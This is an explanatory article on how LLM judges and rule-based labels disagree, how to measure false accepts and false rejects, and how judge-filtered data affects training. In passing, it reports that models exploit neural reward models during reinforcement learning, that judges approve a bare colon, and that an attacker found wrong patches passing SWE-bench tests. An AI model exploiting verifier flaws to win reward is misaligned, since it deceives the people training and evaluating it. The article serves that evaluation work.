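# LLM judges and deterministic labels: measuring the gap, and what judge-based acceptance does to training data

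## What are judges, labels and acceptance?

Language models increasingly learn from text that other language models wrote. A model produces many candidate answers, a check accepts or rejects each one, and the same model or a successor trains on the accepted answers. The check may be a language model prompted or trained to return a verdict of accept or reject, which researchers call an LLM (large language model) judge. Or it may be a fixed rule, such as an answer key, a test suite or a program that checks proofs. A fixed rule gives each output a deterministic label, correct or incorrect, which is the same every time. "Verifier" covers both judges and rules. When outputs have both a verdict and a label, researchers can count the judge's mistakes and study how they affect a model trained on the outputs the judge accepted.

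### One answer and one program, graded twice

If a maths question's answer key is 1/2 and a solution ends in 0.5, the rule in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) would label the solution "correct". A pattern match first extracts the final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box (if there is no box, the rule takes the last number in the text). The algebra library SymPy then tests whether that answer equals the key. A cruder rule that compares the two strings character by character would mark the same solution wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses this mismatch to show that rules make mistakes too.

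A judge works from a prompt, which in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the AI company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, contains the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. The judge has to write an analysis and then answer "correct" or "incorrect". If the reference answer is 1/2, a competent judge will almost certainly accept 0.5. It might also accept 0.05 if the working above it reads well, because nothing in the procedure forces the judge to compare the two numbers.

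Suppose a program that should return the largest number in a list starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The code rule in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* runs a program in isolation against a set of unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the required output. It allows ten seconds per test and gives a 1 only if every test passes. A test with the list −5, −2 exposes the bug, since the program returns 0 instead of −2. If no test uses a list of only negative numbers, the program passes and the label is wrong. A judge reads the code instead. It may spot the bug without any test, or it may accept the program because the loop looks tidy and conventional.

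Deterministic graders differ from LLM judges in that anyone can read their rules and work out the result on a new output. A judge's criterion is partly in its prompt and partly in billions of learned weights, so the only dependable way to find out how it will grade a given kind of output is to try it. Repeatability alone does not separate the two. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact string match, a maths checker, test execution and an LLM judge, each for different datasets. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It ran on fixed hardware at temperature zero (the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word), so its yes-or-no output was also almost deterministic.

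### Why pipelines use judges

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that checks the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (lists of grading criteria), describes how rubric scores extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer to check against. For other tasks, a rule can check only part of the answer. The answer to a question about an image, for example, may include a number that a rule can check and a description that no rule can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each criterion separately. If a criterion is checkable, a language model extracts the relevant part of the answer and a deterministic rule grades it. An LLM judge grades the other criteria.

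In other tasks, a rule exists but is too rigid. The models in *VTool-R1* (2025) answer questions about charts in free-form text. An exact string match would often mark these answers wrong because of their wording, so a lightweight judge compares each one with the reference. In mathematics, the same answer can be written in different notation. One common checker, which appears in the audit *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a small tolerance, then a symbolic comparison. Such details greatly affect which answers pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that four configurations of widely used maths checkers accept from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that are mathematically identical to the answer key.

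*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports the most striking figures in favour of judges. It tested 168 maths answers with trusted labels, chosen because math-verify, a popular rule-based checker, disagreed on them with OpenAI's o3 acting as a judge. Math-verify matched the label on 10 of the answers (5.95%), while a different judge, built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 160. This shows that when math-verify and a strong judge conflict on hard notation, the judge is usually right, but it doesn't show how often math-verify fails on ordinary answers.

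### Three uses of a verdict

A verdict can serve as a score in a report, a filter on training data, or a reward, and the same mistake has different consequences in each case.

When a judge's verdict is used only as a reported score, a wrong verdict misleads readers but doesn't change the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists results on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. When the developers trained their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for longer, its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, while its scores in mathematics and instruction following rose. The chat answers may have got worse, or they may only have moved away from the kind the judge prefers.

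When a judge is used as a filter, its verdict decides whether an example enters the training set. The verdict isn't kept with the example, so training treats a wrong solution that the judge accepted the same as a correct one.

Reinforcement learning can use the judge's verdict as a reward, usually 1 or 0, that directly strengthens or weakens the behaviour behind the output. The updated model then generates the next batch, so the judge soon scores outputs that its earlier verdicts helped to shape. Training pushes up the judge's average score, which can diverge from the true reward, the average score under the trusted label.

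DeepSeek's engineers refused to use neural networks as a source of reward for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. But when the same team assembled a fine-tuning set, they used DeepSeek-V3, one of their earlier models, to filter part of the data by judging it against reference answers.

That fine-tuning set came from rejection sampling. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) define it in *DeepSeekMath*, a model writes outputs for a set of questions, a verifier filters them by whether their answers are correct, and the model trains on those that pass. Training raises the probability of each kept output, word by word, just as if a person had written it as an example answer, and gives them all equal weight. A well-known version is *STaR*, in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a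 model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in the answer key's answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. They assumed that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better reasoning, but their filter checked only the final answer, so lucky guesses also passed. DeepSeek later sampled several responses per question, kept only those marked correct, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples.

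Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, also uses the rejected answers. The model writes a group of answers to one question (16 in DeepSeek-R1), and the verifier gives each a reward. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets roughly +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If the verifier accepts 12 of 16, each accepted answer gets only +0.58, so accepted answers have more influence on questions the model mostly fails. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Earlier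 methods trained a second large model to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure as comparing multiple answers to a single question.

### Counting the errors

For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If it judges 1,000 outputs and 300 are correct, the base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are correct before any filtering, is 30%. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on the judge's verdict and the label.

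| | Label: correct | Label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 270 (true accepts) | 210 (false accepts) | 480 |
| **Judge rejects** | 30 (false rejects) | 490 (true rejects) | 520 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A false accept, which most papers call a false positive, is a wrong output that the judge accepts. A false reject, or false negative, is a correct output that the judge rejects. Each rate is a share of one column's total in the table. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, 210 of 700, or 30%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects, 30 of 300, or 10%.

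Someone who trains on the accepted outputs needs a rate calculated from a row instead. Acceptance precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 270 of 480, or 56.25%. Almost 44% of the accepted data is therefore wrong, a share that is easy to confuse with the false-accept rate of 30%. The share of wrong data would change with the base rate, even if the judge stayed the same.

Youden's J combines the two error rates into one number. It is the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Gupta and Joshi write it equivalently as 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often scores 0, and a judge that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones has a negative score. The error rates, and therefore J, are calculated as if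 every label were true. If the tests missed the bug in the program that starts its maximum at 0, that program would be labelled correct.

### Errors with and without a pattern

The four counts don't show which outputs the judge gets wrong. Suppose one judge accepts each wrong output with a 30% chance, whatever it contains, while another accepts every wrong answer within 1% of the key and rejects the rest. Suppose also that 210 of the 700 wrong answers are that close. If both judges reject 30 of the correct outputs, they produce the same table. But the data the first judge accepts contains a mix of different mistakes, while the data the second accepts contains the same kind of mistake 210 times.

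*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the question or the output. The judge with the 30% chance makes random errors. The researchers built several systematic errors into an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker, which rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical layout or were in English, and accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value or contained a chosen keyword. Random error rates stay constant while a model trains, but systematic error rates can change because the model may produce the feature more or less often.

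A judge at temperature zero makes hardly any errors that are random in the strict sense, because it treats the same output almost the same way every time. Calling its errors "random" therefore assumes that they follow no pattern a model could learn. Egashira and colleagues point out that most earlier analyses of verifier error relied on this assumption.

Some systematic false accepts are also exploitable, which Gupta and Joshi define to mean that the model in training can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They cite LLM judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon, which any model can write. A judge that is lenient on chemistry questions also makes systematic errors, but the model cannot exploit them because it does not choose its questions.

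### A pipeline from 2026

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) aimed to train an AI agent that hands parts of a job to subagents to grant each one only the files and tools it needs. The researchers used GLM-5.2 to invent tasks and carry them out, which produced 4,413 trajectories, or full records of an agent's steps. There was no answer key, so GLM-5.2 also acted as judge. It read the task, the permissions, the trajectory and the finished product, and checked whether the agent had completed the task, stayed within its permissions, actually used the instructions it was given, and worked in a natural way. It passed 2,871 trajectories (65%), which became the training set. The most common reason for rejection was an incorrect or incomplete product, with 895 cases.

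To test the judge, the researchers drew 100 trajectories at random from the unfiltered set and gave them, with the same criteria, to a second model, GPT-6 Sol. The two models reached the same overall decision on 91. *From Procedures to Permissions* accurately describes this as a measure of sensitivity to the choice of judge, but it also takes the result as support for the filter, which is a larger inference. On the nine trajectories where the models disagreed, one of them must have been wrong. On each of the other 91, they may both have been right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from their agreement. Two copies of the imaginary judge above would agree on all 1,000 outputs and pass the same 210 wrong ones. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

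The judge's verdicts probably carried real information about quality, because filtering by them improved the results of training. On ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents, the larger of the two models in the study completed 45.0% of tasks before this training, 49.2% after training on unfiltered trajectories and 56.6% after training on filtered ones. We still don't know how many of the 2,871 accepted trajectories were correct, because measuring that would require a sample with trusted labels, from people or from rules. A rule could have checked one criterion. The trajectories record which files each subagent touched, so a script could have checked the 129 that the judge faulted for opening protected files and looked for others that the judge missed.

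## What exactly is the gap between a judge and a label?

With trusted labels for a few hundred of the GLM-5.2 trajectories, the researchers could have compared the judge's verdicts with the truth, but they would still have had to choose how to measure the gap. It could be the share of outputs on which the judge and the label disagree, the difference between the judge's pass rate and the true one, the judge's false positive and false negative rates, or the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A judge can look good by one of these measures and bad by another.

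In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), for example, an LLM judge and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and they agreed on 88.3% of them. The humans passed 72.0% of the answers and the judge passed 62.1%, so the judge's pass rate understated GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points. But the judge wrongly accepted only 0.9% of all the answers, so about 98.6% of those it accepted were correct, which is excellent for a training set. Most of its mistakes were rejections of correct answers, such as those that were right but underspecified.

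### From error rates to pass rate and precision

Three numbers are enough to work out the rest: the base rate, written θ, the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts (TPR, for true positive rate) and the false-accept rate (FPR, for false positive rate). Of all outputs, a share θ·TPR is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − θ)·FPR is wrong and accepted. Together they make up the acceptance rate a, which is also the judge's pass rate:

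a = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR

precision = θ·TPR / a

J = TPR − FPR

J doesn't contain θ. The other two do, so a judge with fixed error rates has a different pass rate and a different precision on every mix of outputs. The table shows this for the imaginary judge, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. (Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement corrected for chance.)

| Base rate | Judge's pass rate | Precision | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | J |
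|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 85% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 48% | 56% | 76% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 36% | 25% | 72% | 0.28 | 0.60 |

At a base rate of 75%, the judge's pass rate is exactly right, but only because its errors happen to cancel. Out of 1,000 outputs, it wrongly rejects 75 and wrongly accepts 75. Even so, 15% of its verdicts are wrong, and 10% of the outputs that enter the training set should have been rejected.

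*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a judge that has the same error rates. Its pass rate is too high when the base rate is below 75% and too low when the base rate is above it. The crossing point is the false-accept rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.3/0.4. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the pass rate for this bias, but the correction doesn't identify which accepted outputs are wrong.

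At a base rate of 10%, the judge accepts 90 correct outputs and 270 wrong ones, so only a quarter of the accepted data is right. Han (2026) explains in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 3 for this judge. Acceptance therefore raises the 1-to-9 odds of a 10% base rate to only 3 to 9, whereas starting odds of 3 to 1 would become 9 to 1. Reaching 90% precision from a 10% base rate would take a ratio of 81, so a judge that still accepted 90% of correct outputs could accept only about 1.1% of wrong ones.

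Generating more outputs doesn't raise precision either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) considers a system that makes N independent attempts at a task and submits one of the accepted attempts at random. If the judge accepts each attempt with probability a, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N, and the chance that the submission is correct is the precision times that probability. As N grows, the probability approaches 1, so the chance of submitting a correct answer levels off at the precision. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including a correct answer, but with the imaginary judge the system submits a correct answer just under 25% of the time.

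*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the base rate. The imaginary judge's gain is 26 points at a base rate of 30% and 15 points at both 10% and 75%. Across 144 solver-judge pairs, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved when the solver retried until the judge accepted. The prediction was better with up to ten attempts than with up to three, as expected, since verifier gain describes the limit of many attempts.

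### Which number suits which use

When someone reports a single model's pass rate, the relevant gap is a − θ, the error in the score. When they compare two models, it is J, because the judge multiplies the true difference by J, provided its error rates are the same for both models. If one model gets 30% of questions right and another gets 40%, the imaginary judge passes 48% and 54% of their answers, so it reports a ten-point difference as six points.

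Precision matters most for a filter because a false accept puts a wrong example into the training set, while a false reject usually just means generating another output. TPR still matters because a low TPR means the filter discards many correct outputs.

When a judge's verdicts are used as a reward, its two error rates matter separately. Reinforcement learning uses rejections as well as acceptances, and the base rate changes as the model improves, so precision measured at the start of training soon becomes outdated. If the errors are random, J summarises how much of the true signal remains in the verdicts.

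### Why agreement and kappa mislead

Raw agreement, which validation studies quote most often, depends heavily on the larger class. At a base rate of 10%, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the label on 90% of outputs. That is higher than the imaginary judge's 72%, even though rejecting everything supplies no training data.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives the formula as κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the label kept their pass rates but were independent. For the imaginary judge at a base rate of 30%, P_e is 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.508, so κ is (0.76 − 0.508)/0.492, or about 0.51, compared with 0 for the judge that rejects everything.

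Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. On that benchmark, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, compared with 0.60 for the imaginary judge at the same level of agreement.

But kappa also depends on the base rate, and in the table it falls from 0.60 to 0.28 while the judge stays the same. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because it is supposed to be robust when one class is rare. The results in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, which compared judges with human annotators on rule violations by coding agents, suggest otherwise. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two others.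 *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to the rarity of those violations. When almost every run is harmless, P_e is close to 1, and a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa down to about zero.

That explains why kappa can be small but not why it can be negative. For yes-or-no verdicts, P_o − P_e equals 2θ(1 − θ)J, so kappa always has the same sign as J. A negative value means the judge flagged real violations slightly less often than it flagged harmless runs. With so few violations in the sample, this result is only weak evidence that the judge is useless, though it doesn't support the claim that the judge works.

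For acceptance decisions, kappa has a worse problem, which it shares with raw agreement. Neither depends on the direction of the mistakes. Take the 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 30%, where the imaginary judge makes 210 false accepts and 30 false rejects. Now suppose that another judge, on other outputs, makes 30 false accepts and 210 false rejects, with the same numbers of true accepts and true rejects. Agreement is still 76% and kappa is still 0.51, but precision is 90% instead of 56%. (The base rate is also higher, at 48%.)

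Agreement figures can hide a high false-accept rate because they don't separate false accepts from false rejects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebVoyager's developers tested their judge for web-browsing agents on 300 tasks and found 85.3% agreement with human annotators and a kappa of 0.70, about as good as agreement between humans. On a new set of agent runs, Rosset and colleagues found that the same judge had a false-accept rate of at least 45%. They used different runs and replaced the original GPT-4V with GPT-4o, so we can't tell from either test how much of the problem was there from the start.

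### The case for J, and where it fails

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing judges by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. Labelled test sets often have many more examples of one class than the other, and J doesn't change with that balance as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Swapping which class counts as positive also leaves J unchanged, but it can change precision and F1 (a common score that combines precision with TPR).

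A simulation covered 100,000 scenarios, each with five models to rank and three judges with random error rates. In 75.2% of scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This is good evidence for using balanced accuracy, or equivalently Youden's J, to choose a judge for comparing models. The simulation didn't measure the purity of what a judge accepts, so it isn't evidence about filters.

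In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges grade 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are positive. The first judge accepts 50 of the positives and 20 of the negatives, for a J of 0.225. The second accepts 40 positives and no negatives, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because its J is higher. But if the positives are correct solutions and the accepted outputs become training data, the first judge's data is 71% correct and the second's is 100% correct. The first judge's ten extra correct solutions are hardly worth the 20 wrong ones that come with them. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and they advise also checking the full table of errors.

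Judges with the same J can differ widely in precision. A strict judge that accepts 65% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, the same as the imaginary judge. From 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 30%, the strict judge passes 195 correct and 35 wrong, so its precision is 85%, compared with 56% for the imaginary judge. J is the difference between TPR and FPR, whereas precision depends on their ratio, which is 3 for the imaginary judge and 13 for the strict one. For a filter, it makes sense to use J to rule out judges whose verdicts carry little information, then choose among the rest by precision at the expected base rate and by how many correct outputs they keep.

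### What a specification has to fix

All of these numbers depend on the answers being graded as well as on the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to the same biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. A figure for the gap therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

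Anyone measuring the gap should start with the unit the judge grades, which might be a final answer, a full solution, a single step or an agent's whole run. Rosset and colleagues give each run of a web agent two labels, one for process and one for outcome. If an agent finds the right product but hits a login wall before it can add it to the cart, it succeeds on process and fails on outcome. A judge that grades the agent's conduct would disagree with a label that records the end state, though neither would be wrong.

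Measuring the gap requires stating exactly how labels are assigned and what they are meant to certify. A test suite may be too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models wrote test suites that caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong programs but passed only 19% to 42% of correct ones. If such suites supplied the labels, many of a judge's correct accepts would look like false accepts. Suites that passed a known correct solution rejected at most 5% of the other correct programs, so running a suite on such a solution is an easy way to check for this problem. A suite can also be too lenient. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), manual inspection of model-written changes to open-source projects found incorrect code that had passed the projects' own tests.

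Sometimes the label and the judge measure different things. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the label recorded whether an answer repeated one planted false claim, while the judge could flag any conflict with the source documents. Human reviewers checked 25 answers that the judge seemed to have flagged wrongly. They found no clear mistakes by the judge, and in 22 of the answers it had found a real error other than the planted claim.

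How often a judge accepts wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong maths solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot because these models tend to build a coherent argument on an early mistake, whereas weak models contradict themselves. Lu and colleagues add that judges that are good at solving problems themselves are more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own model family.

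The difficulty of the questions also affects how often judges err, mainly through false rejects. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct solutions because their own answers were wrong.

The judge's exact version and prompt belong in the specification because small changes to either can change both error rates. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave GPT-4o a correct and a buggy program for each of 164 Python tasks, without letting it run any tests. When the prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. When a longer prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73% of the correct programs and accepted none of the buggy ones. J fell from 0.71 to 0.27, while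 precision rose from 97% to 100%. The longer prompt is worse by J, but someone building a filter might still prefer it if they have plenty of programs to spare.

What a judge sees can matter as much as which model it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply rejected 33 of 100 faultless runs. It could not tell faulty runs from their faultless originals for the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 and rejected none of the faultless runs. The instructions explain part of the gain, since the model did clearly worse when it saw the full record but was asked only about the reply.

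A reference answer helps a judge only if it is right and complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but that didn't match the reference answers. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges deliberately false solutions, and in some cases the judges awarded almost no marks to correct student answers.

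If the judge returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold for acceptance, and each threshold gives a different pair of error rates. They also have to choose how many times to call the judge. Two independent acceptances from the imaginary judge would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 9 instead of 3, but a judge that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again. Han considers a judge that accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones, when half of all answers are correct. If its verdicts were independent, about 0.0006% of the answers it accepted ten times in a row would be wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, 1.8% would be wrong.

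Judges also return invalid verdicts, for instance when they run out of space before they reach a decision. Zhou and colleagues count each of these as half an acceptance, while Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack a final answer in the required format. A working filter can do neither, since it has to keep or drop each output. If long, difficult solutions cause most of the invalid verdicts, discarding those verdicts probably makes the judge look better than it is. Finally, how the verdict is used determines which measure of the gap matters most.

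### A specification for a small coding filter

Suppose a team wants to train a model on the model's own solutions to 2,000 short Python tasks, but has unit tests for only 200 of the tasks. The team plans to filter all the solutions with a judge and use the 200 tasks with tests to find out how good the filter is. At five programs per task, those 200 tasks give 1,000 programs with both a verdict from the judge and a label from the tests.

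| Item | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Unit judged | One complete program |
| Label rule | Correct if the program passes every unit test, with ten seconds per test. The team uses a test suite only if it passes a known correct solution. |
| What the label certifies | Right results on the tested inputs, but not on other inputs, and nothing about speed or style |
| Model and questions | The model that the team will train, at the sampling settings of the real run, on 200 tasks picked at random from the 2,000 |
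| Judge | One dated version of one model at temperature zero, with a saved prompt that asks only whether the code meets the requirement |
| What the judge sees | The task description and the code, without tests or a reference solution |
| Acceptance threshold | A single "yes" |
| Invalid verdicts | Any reply other than "yes" or "no" counts as a rejection, and the team reports how many there were |
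| Use of the verdict | Accepted programs enter the fine-tuning set with equal weight, so the team reports precision first, then the base rate, TPR and FPR |

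## When a judge and a label disagree, which is wrong?

Unit tests, answer keys and the code that compares answers with them can all be wrong, so some of the judge's recorded errors are errors in the labels. The coding team's plan doesn't account for this, because it treats every label from the unit tests as true. For the imaginary judge at a base rate of 30%, the judge and the rule disagree on 240 of the 1,000 outputs. The judge accepts 210 that the rule rejects and rejects 30 that the rule accepts.

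### The rule rejects and the judge accepts

Rules that match answers against a key mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. For example, a string comparison rejects 0.5 if the key is 1/2. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to more than 250,000 maths problems, with four answers per problem. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models compared each of these with the key and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one that was wrong. The most common cause of the mistakes was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

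The 38.5% is the share of the rule's rejections that were correct answers, though *TinyV*'s abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The false-reject rate, by contrast, is the share of correct answers that the rule rejected. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. If the rule accepted the 774,000 answers outside those rejections and was right every time, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 774,000 weren't in the required format and because the two models may have missed correct answers that the rule had rejected.

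Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar figure using a different method. They used GPT-4o to label answers to problems from four maths datasets, after checking that its labels agreed closely with human ones. Popular rule-based checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, but over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. They wrongly rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest dataset and more than 40% on general science questions. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models.

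Both audits use language models to judge which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids this by rewriting answer keys in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection must be a mistake. The range of 53.8% to 95.2% given earlier comes from this audit. At the default setting of math-verify, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Two settings of math-verify gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. Real models don't add stray full stops as often as the audit did, so its figures aren't false-reject rates for real outputs. But the results suggest that a few lines of code to tidy up the text would prevent many false rejects without a judge.

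Judges often accept wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested an LLM judge and a rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Gupta and Joshi report the error rates. The judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, while the rule accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. This gives the judge a J of 0.50, against 0.90 for the rule. The test covered only one judge, on the kind of problem that suits rules best. Some judges approve replies with no content. Others are too strict. Gupta and Joshi also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, which accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

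When the rule rejects an answer and the judge accepts it, the chance that the judge is right depends on its error rates and on the share of the rule's rejected answers that are actually correct. We can calculate that chance by using this share as the base rate in the formula for precision. In the *TinyV* audit, the share was at least 38.5%. At 38.5%, the imaginary judge, with its usual error rates, would be right about 65% of the rejected answers it accepted. In the data from Huang and colleagues, random guessing had a precision of 17%, so only about 17% of the rule's rejected answers were correct, and the same judge would be right about 38% of the time.

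Huang and colleagues also measured this directly. They gave ten small judges the answers that one of the rules had not accepted. When a judge accepted one of them, it was right 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the judge. These judges do better than the imaginary one because they accept few wrong answers. For example, the averages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B imply that it accepted only about 3% of wrong answers. That judge also had the answer key, which makes the task much easier.

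### The rule accepts and the judge rejects

Test suites often have the opposite fault and accept wrong programs. MBPP, a popular set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones.

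Many of those programs weren't wrong. Zhang trained the model with the original tests as its reward and collected all 2,821 programs that passed them during training but failed the extended tests. An audit of every one found that 1,342, or 47.6%, were truly wrong. In most of the others, the problem was in the extended tests. Some rejected correct code, some used inputs that the task didn't allow, some required a different convention, and some ran out of time. A few tasks produced many of the cases, so the 95% interval for the wrong share is wide, from 36% to 61%. For two other small models, the wrong share was 45% and 63%.

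If about half of the 15.3% were also truly wrong, roughly 7% of the programs that pass MBPP's original tests would be incorrect. The imaginary judge would reject 70% of those, but also 10% of the correct programs, which are far more numerous. About a third of its rejections of these programs would be right. When a judge rejects a program that passed, it is therefore better to write another test for the program than to relabel it.

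More elaborate test suites can also pass wrong code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker searched for incorrect code changes that passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% when limited to one attempt. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, not how often an ordinary model's mistakes pass.

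A team with no tests might ask a language model to write some, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that such tests tend to err the other way and reject correct programs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments of 222 agent tasks and asked them to write a checker for each task. It ran the checkers on 4,993 prepared solutions, some correct and some wrong. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. The best model overall, GPT-6-astra, wrote checkers that accepted 67% of correct solutions and rejected 95% of wrong ones.

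In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejects came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In separate runs of GPT-6-astra, about a third of the checkers did this. One of them had to identify three office items in a customer's order, but its list of keywords left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions.

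The coding team would catch such a checker, because it uses a test suite only if a known correct solution passes. But this precaution won't catch a checker that accepts the known solution and rejects other valid ones. Yin and colleagues traced eight faulty checkers to models that had tested them only on the kind of solution the checkers already accepted. A second correct solution in a different style would help catch such mistakes.

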